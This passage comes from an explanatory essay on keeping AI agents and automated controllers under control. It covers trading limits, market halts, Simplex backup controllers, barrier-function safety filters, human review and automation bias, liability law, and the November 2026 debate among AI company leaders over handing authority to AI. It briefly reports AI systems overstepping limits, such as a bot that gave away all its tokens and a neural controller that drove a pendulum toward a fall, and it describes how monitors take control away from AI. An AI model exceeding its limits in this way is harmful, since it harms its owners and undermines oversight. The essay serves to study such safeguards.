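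The rule also covers orders that a customer's AI agent sends through a broker. But its financial limits are meant to protect the broker and the market, so an order that puts a saver's entire $30,000 into one company could pass every check. The saver still needs a separate limit on how much the agent can put into any one company.

### Pausing a whole market

Exchanges can stop trading for everyone, and the Bank of England is considering this kind of control for faulty AI models. South Korea has two versions. A *circuit breaker* stops all share trading for 20 minutes after the main index falls by more than 8%. The halt on 6 November was the tenth this year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A *sidecar* stops only program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once. It starts when index futures fall by at least 5%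 for a minute, and it lasts five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The sidecar is the better model for AI agents because it stops automated trading but lets people keep trading.

Trading halts may also speed up the fall they are meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in an economic model that prices become more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. MIT Sloan explains that investors fear being unable to sell during a halt, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. China introduced halts in January 2016, with thresholds at 5% and 7%. The market hit both twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system.

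By contrast, WFE, the industry body for exchanges, studied four US halts in March 2020 and found that traders held back just before them and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own halts, but the study used detailed trading data. The thresholds may explain some of the difference from China. The US thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, according to Backpack Learn, so the gap between the first and second is much larger than it was in China. AI agents could speed up the fall towards a halt if they all learned to sell just before a threshold.

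### A simple controller that takes over

When software blocks an order, the account stays as it was, but a moving machine still needs something to control it after a command is blocked. The Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, pairs an AI controller that performs well but may be unreliable with a simple, safe backup controller that engineers can analyse. A monitor selects which one controls the machine.

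Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a pendulum that has to stay balanced upright on a rotating arm. They estimated which combinations of position and speed the safe controller could recover from, and scored each from 0 (perfect balance) to 1 (the edge of the recoverable region). The monitor ran every two milliseconds and switched to the safe controller when the score reached 1. It returned control to the AI, a small neural network, only when the score fell below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers could have kept swapping. In one test, the neural network responded to a strong push by driving the pendulum towards a fall, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which restored the balance.

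*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the AI's authority instead of fully verifying it. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that the neural network is safe, but they do have to choose the right moment to take control away from it. One bad command could carry a machine beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should use a prediction of the machine's next state. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments.

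The backup must also differ from the main controller, since identical copies of a program contain the same faults. The AI must be unable to interfere with the backup. Nesti and colleagues ran the backup and monitor in an isolated part of the computer, where they could also take over if the neural network crashed or produced its output late.

A business could use the same design, with an AI agent managing its finances and a fixed rule as the backup. The switch to the rule would have to come early enough to save the company, because new funds can take months to arrive.

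### Keeping a margin positive

A safety filter leaves the AI in charge but corrects its dangerous actions. One kind uses a *control barrier function*, which measures how far a system is from danger. Its value is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe region. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic rule that the next step should not reduce this value too quickly.

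Suppose a tank has a limit of 100 and is now at 90, so the margin is 10. If each step may use at most 30% of the margin, then

next margin ≥ 0.7 × current margin.

The next margin must be at least 7, so the level may rise only to 93. The highest levels allowed in the next two steps are 95.1 and about 96.6. After n steps the maximum is 100 − 10 × 0.7^n, so the level can approach 100 but never reach it. If the AI outputs a target level of 92, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the target is 98, the filter reduces it to 93, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

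The guarantee fails if no available action satisfies the rule. Suppose rain adds 5 at every step and the drain can remove only 1. The level will rise to 94, then 98, then 102, whatever the filter does. Engineers therefore need a function that accounts for the equipment's limits, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls the difficulty of constructing one a well-known drawback. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the gauge reads 6 too low, the tank is full when the gauge shows 94.

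Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested such filters on a simulated robot arm with moving obstacles. In one set of tasks:

| Filter | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.5% | 14.5% |
| Obstacles located once, at the start | 62% | 79.5% | 34% |
| Obstacles tracked at every step | 29% | 66.5% | 54.5% |

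The filter with old information was mathematically sound but allowed collisions in most attempts because the obstacles had moved. The better filter protected only the robot's gripper, not the rest of its arm. With it, the robot completed fewer tasks in this set than it did without a filter, but more in two of the three other sets with moving obstacles.

### What stopping leaves behind

Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop if no safe action exists. That suits a robot arm on a table, but other systems can do harm by stopping. A safe state is the condition a system goes into when its controller can't be trusted, and it has to suit the job.

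When a trading agent stops, its positions stay open. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after it stopped sending orders, and it could lose more if prices kept moving against it. Selling everything immediately can also be costly, since a large sale pushes the price down. A better emergency stop cancels unfilled orders and blocks any trade that adds risk, but still allows gradual sales.

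A driverless car that stops can block an ambulance, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco, and one that pulls over can drag a person trapped underneath. The car therefore needs more than one fallback. It should normally leave the traffic lane, but stay still after a collision that may have injured someone. Firefighters should also have a quick way to move it.

If an AI system that controls a power grid becomes unreliable, the safe response is to disconnect it and return to ordinary controls. Switching off the grid would cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Freezing the AI's last settings would also be risky, because settings that suit demand at 3 a.m. may be wrong by breakfast. Similarly, if a benefits office's AI system becomes unreliable, the office should suspend new cancellations and keep paying people, since stopping everything would leave them without money.

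### The costs of limits and stops

Even a very accurate monitor will often stop cars needlessly in a large fleet. Suppose a monitor checks a car once a second and raises a false alarm in one check per million. If the car drives 24 hours a day, the monitor makes 86,400 checks a day and stops it needlessly about once every 12 days. A fleet of 4,000 such cars makes about 350 needless stops a day, and some will block traffic. A higher alarm threshold reduces these stops but makes the monitor miss more real dangers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, in which the safe backup controller shares information with the AI controller to reduce needless takeovers.

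Limits also reduce gains. If a stock doubles, an account with a 20% cap on any one stock grows by 20%, while an account that held only that stock doubles. The owner may then be tempted to raise the cap, usually after a run of good results has made the agent look safer than it is. It helps to delay any increase in a limit by, say, a week and to let decreases apply at once.

A freeze and trading limits prevented crashes in a simulated market, but if many real buyers used agents with the same freeze, the agents would all stop buying at once, just when sellers needed them.

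Restarting machines can be as disruptive as stopping them. Suppose AI controls 100,000 electric heaters of 2 kilowatts each, and a fault makes them all switch to a simple thermostat. If most are off and the thermostats turn them on together, demand could jump by up to 200 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. That might endanger the grid even though each house is in its safe state. If each heater waited a random time of up to half an hour before turning on, demand would rise gradually enough for the grid's operators to respond.

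## Human review and legal responsibility

A hard limit can stop an agent from spending more than $1,000, but it can't detect an unfair loan refusal. Institutions usually rely on a person to notice decisions that stay within every limit but are still wrong, and that person may also get the blame.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to read the case, and information that doesn't come from the AI system. A loan officer who sees only an AI summary can check whether it supports the recommendation, but she needs the payslips and bank statements to check whether it is true. She should also write down her own view before she sees the system's answer.

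The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. The chairman of the humanities endowment spotted weak reasons for cancelling grants but couldn't stop the cancellations. A reviewer can also lose that authority less visibly, for example if a manager counts approvals per hour.

Reviewers also need practice at making the decision themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall.

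The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine work, but automation has removed the routine work that built the skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens.

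### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested the second kind in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors could ignore the advice, and all had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The average score was about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the errors. Because half their cases contained an error, those doctors had far more chances to become suspicious than they would with a good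 system. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

In a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. This may have more to do with how little a single case reveals than with laziness. A lender can't tell from one application that a model rejects too many women, but an analyst with 10,000 decisions can.

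The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly varied the conditions under which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. People who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A bank could create the same problem by requiring a written explanation for every rejection but none for an approval. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, though a reviewer who distrusts everything would also reject many good decisions.

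People can miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same happens when people review AI decisions, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer.

### Twenty errors a day

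Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 2% of them are wrong, which is 20 errors. If reviewers catch 70%, they stop 14 errors and 6 pass. At 30 seconds per decision, the review takes

1,000 × 30 = 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes.

That is more than a full working day without a break. If tiredness cuts the catch rate to 40%, 12 errors pass each day.

Reviewers also reject some correct decisions. If they reject 1% of the 980 correct ones, they add about 10 errors. With the 70% catch rate, the day ends with about 16 wrong outcomes, compared with 20 without review. With the 40% catch rate, it ends with about 22, which is worse than no review. This assumes that a wrong rejection does as much harm as a wrong approval. For payments, a wrong rejection usually does less harm, because the bank can send a delayed payment the next day but may never recover money sent to a thief.

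A reviewer could use the same 30,000 seconds to read fewer decisions more carefully. Suppose she spends five minutes on each case and catches 90% of the errors in the cases she reads. She can then read 100 cases a day, chosen at random or because the system or a rule marked them as doubtful.

| Form of review | Cases read | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, alert reviewer | 1,000 | 14 | 6 |
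| Every action, tired reviewer | 1,000 | 8 | 12 |
| Random sample | 100 | About 2 | About 18 |
| Exceptions, if they include 15 of the 20 errors | 100 | 13–14 | 6–7 |
| Exceptions, if they include 5 of the 20 errors | 100 | 4–5 | 15–16 |

Checking a random sample of decisions stops very few errors, but it lets the reviewer estimate how common they are. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 10% overnight, the reviewer would find about 9 errors in the next day's sample instead of 2. Checking just the cases the system flags as uncertain can catch as many errors as an alert reviewer who reads everything, but only if the system gives low confidence scores to the decisions it gets wrong. If it misreads a document and gives its answer a high score, the case won't be flagged.

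Most offices would therefore do better to review a small random sample of unflagged cases along with the exceptions, since the sample shows what the flags miss. They should choose exceptions partly by size, because a rule can flag every payment above $50,000 without relying on the model's confidence.

### Should a person approve everything?

One argument for having a human approve every action is that some errors can't be reversed. A person can recognise an absurd action that nobody thought to forbid. The owner of the Lobstar Wilde bot surely would have done so if the bot had asked before giving away all its tokens. Approval also slows a system down, which gives others time to notice if many systems are making the same mistake. And a person who is named as responsible for a decision has a reason to make it carefully.

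One objection is that constant approval is often unworkable. A person is too slow to approve many machine commands, and approving each trading order wouldn't give a regulator the means Breeden wants for containing agents across the whole market.

Another objection is that people can make good decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024, Nature Human Behaviour) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the systems were older than today's language models, but as AI improves, human changes should do harm on more tasks. However, a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, such as an order that would bankrupt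 the firm.

Weak review can also make other people careless. A bank that believes its staff will catch errors may spend less on testing its AI system and limiting what it can do. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls the reviewer in such a system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision, because the reviewer takes the blame even if they had little control over what happened.

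Having a person approve every action seems right when the actions are irreversible and infrequent enough for a reviewer to read each one properly, such as ending someone's benefits or selling a pension fund's property, but it seems wrong for thousands of small refundable payments. For cases in between, an owner can plant known errors among the real decisions and measure how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers catch only 8 of 20 planted errors, the owner knows that approval is a weak safeguard. The planted errors also give reviewers some practice.

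### User, deployer and provider

When a bank uses another company's AI model to judge loan applications, that company is the *provider*, the bank is the *deployer* and the loan officer is the *user*. When a saver connects an AI agent to a brokerage account, the saver is the user and the AI company is the provider, but it is less clear whether the broker is responsible for the agent.

Organizations that deploy AI have had little success in blaming their software. A US judge held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications of humanities grants. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning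 would apply equally well to a bank's chatbot.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot had looked away from the road to find his phone. It assigned the other 67% to the driver. A company can therefore be liable even when a person was supposed to be supervising, particularly if it could have foreseen that people would stop paying attention.

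The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Someone hurt by a faulty robot could claim under it, while a saver whose AI agent lost their pension would have to rely on a contract or financial law.

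### Retirement advice and trading agents

A *fiduciary* must put the client's interests ahead of its own. Registered investment advisers in the US owe their clients this duty even when they give advice through software, so a firm can't escape it by letting a language model write the advice. An employer must also take care when choosing an AI adviser for its workplace pension plan, and keep checking that the choice is sound.

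A general chatbot's provider is much less likely to owe a saver this duty. Under a 1975 test in US pension law, someone who gives paid investment advice becomes a fiduciary if the advice is regular, fits the client's particular needs and serves, by mutual agreement, as a primary basis for investment decisions. Advice to a subscriber who asks a chatbot about their pension every month might meet some of these conditions. But the provider can deny agreeing that its answers would serve as a basis for decisions, especially if its terms tell users not to rely on them. A 2024 rule would have covered more one-off advice, but courts in Texas blocked it. A saver can therefore get advice that reads like a professional's without the legal protection a professional's client would have.

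The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a customer's best interest when recommending an investment. If a customer's own AI agent chose the shares, the broker can argue that it did not recommend them. Robinhood already disclaims any supervision of agents in its terms.

In a letter of 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether using an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" a broker's obligations, and what liability AI developers have when their agents trade. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether it would have to act in the user's best interest. Other questions covered order-size limits, trade approvals, a process for customer disputes and the risk of herding.

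The question about registration may matter most, because a developer that had to register as an adviser would owe a fiduciary duty, and a customer harmed by a bad recommendation would have a clearer claim against it. But a developer may not know that its general-purpose model is trading shares, so a rule would probably have to focus on companies that market agents for investing or build the connection to the broker. Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC has enough authority to address these risks or needs Congress to act.

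### Rules for banks

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on testing and controlling models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, summarises the new guidance on how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

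On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible way to decide how much human review a system needs. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, so a bank would not violate it by giving an agent too much authority.

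Other laws still apply. A US lender can't use a model's output to excuse discrimination, and it must give rejected applicants its reasons. But there is no binding standard for how a bank should test and supervise the agent itself.

### Credit and infrastructure under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the system only detects fraud. It also treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, including those used in road traffic, electricity, gas, heating, water and important digital services. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident would count, but one that only forecasts electricity prices probably wouldn't.

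The high-risk duties for both uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves the date to 2 December 2027, so lenders have 16 more months to prepare.

Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act requires them to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Deployers will have to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the act sets no minimum time per case, so a lender could appoint a well-trained officer and still give her 1,000 applications a day.

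In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under EU data-protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. A lender therefore can't avoid the law by having a person sign the final letter. People have extra rights over such decisions, including the right to ask for human intervention.

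### The November dispute

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to much more advanced AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical, and they use self-driving cars as an example.

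Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days before the report that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in the month that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

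Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the Axios report on the day it appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called the first "a terrible idea" and his view of the second "mixed", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He thought more autonomy for AI in such tasks would often be desirable and save lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop because of job losses. He also didn't expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build successive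 frontier models fully autonomously.

The reply fits some of his earlier remarks better than others. In February, he had said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which could describe a car's brakes. But in a 2024 essay he had suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That sounds much more like governing, although he added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

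The three men now largely agree that people should stay in control of AI. Altman and Amodei have both called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All three companies sell agents that act for their users, but supporting human control doesn't determine whether a person should approve each trade, check a sample or only be able to switch the agent off.

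Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is more useful, but it doesn't settle every case. It clearly separates driving a taxi, which is a task, from writing a country's laws, which is governing. When a model chooses which of 76,000 government contracts to cancel, it does both, because sorting the files requires judging what the public can do without.
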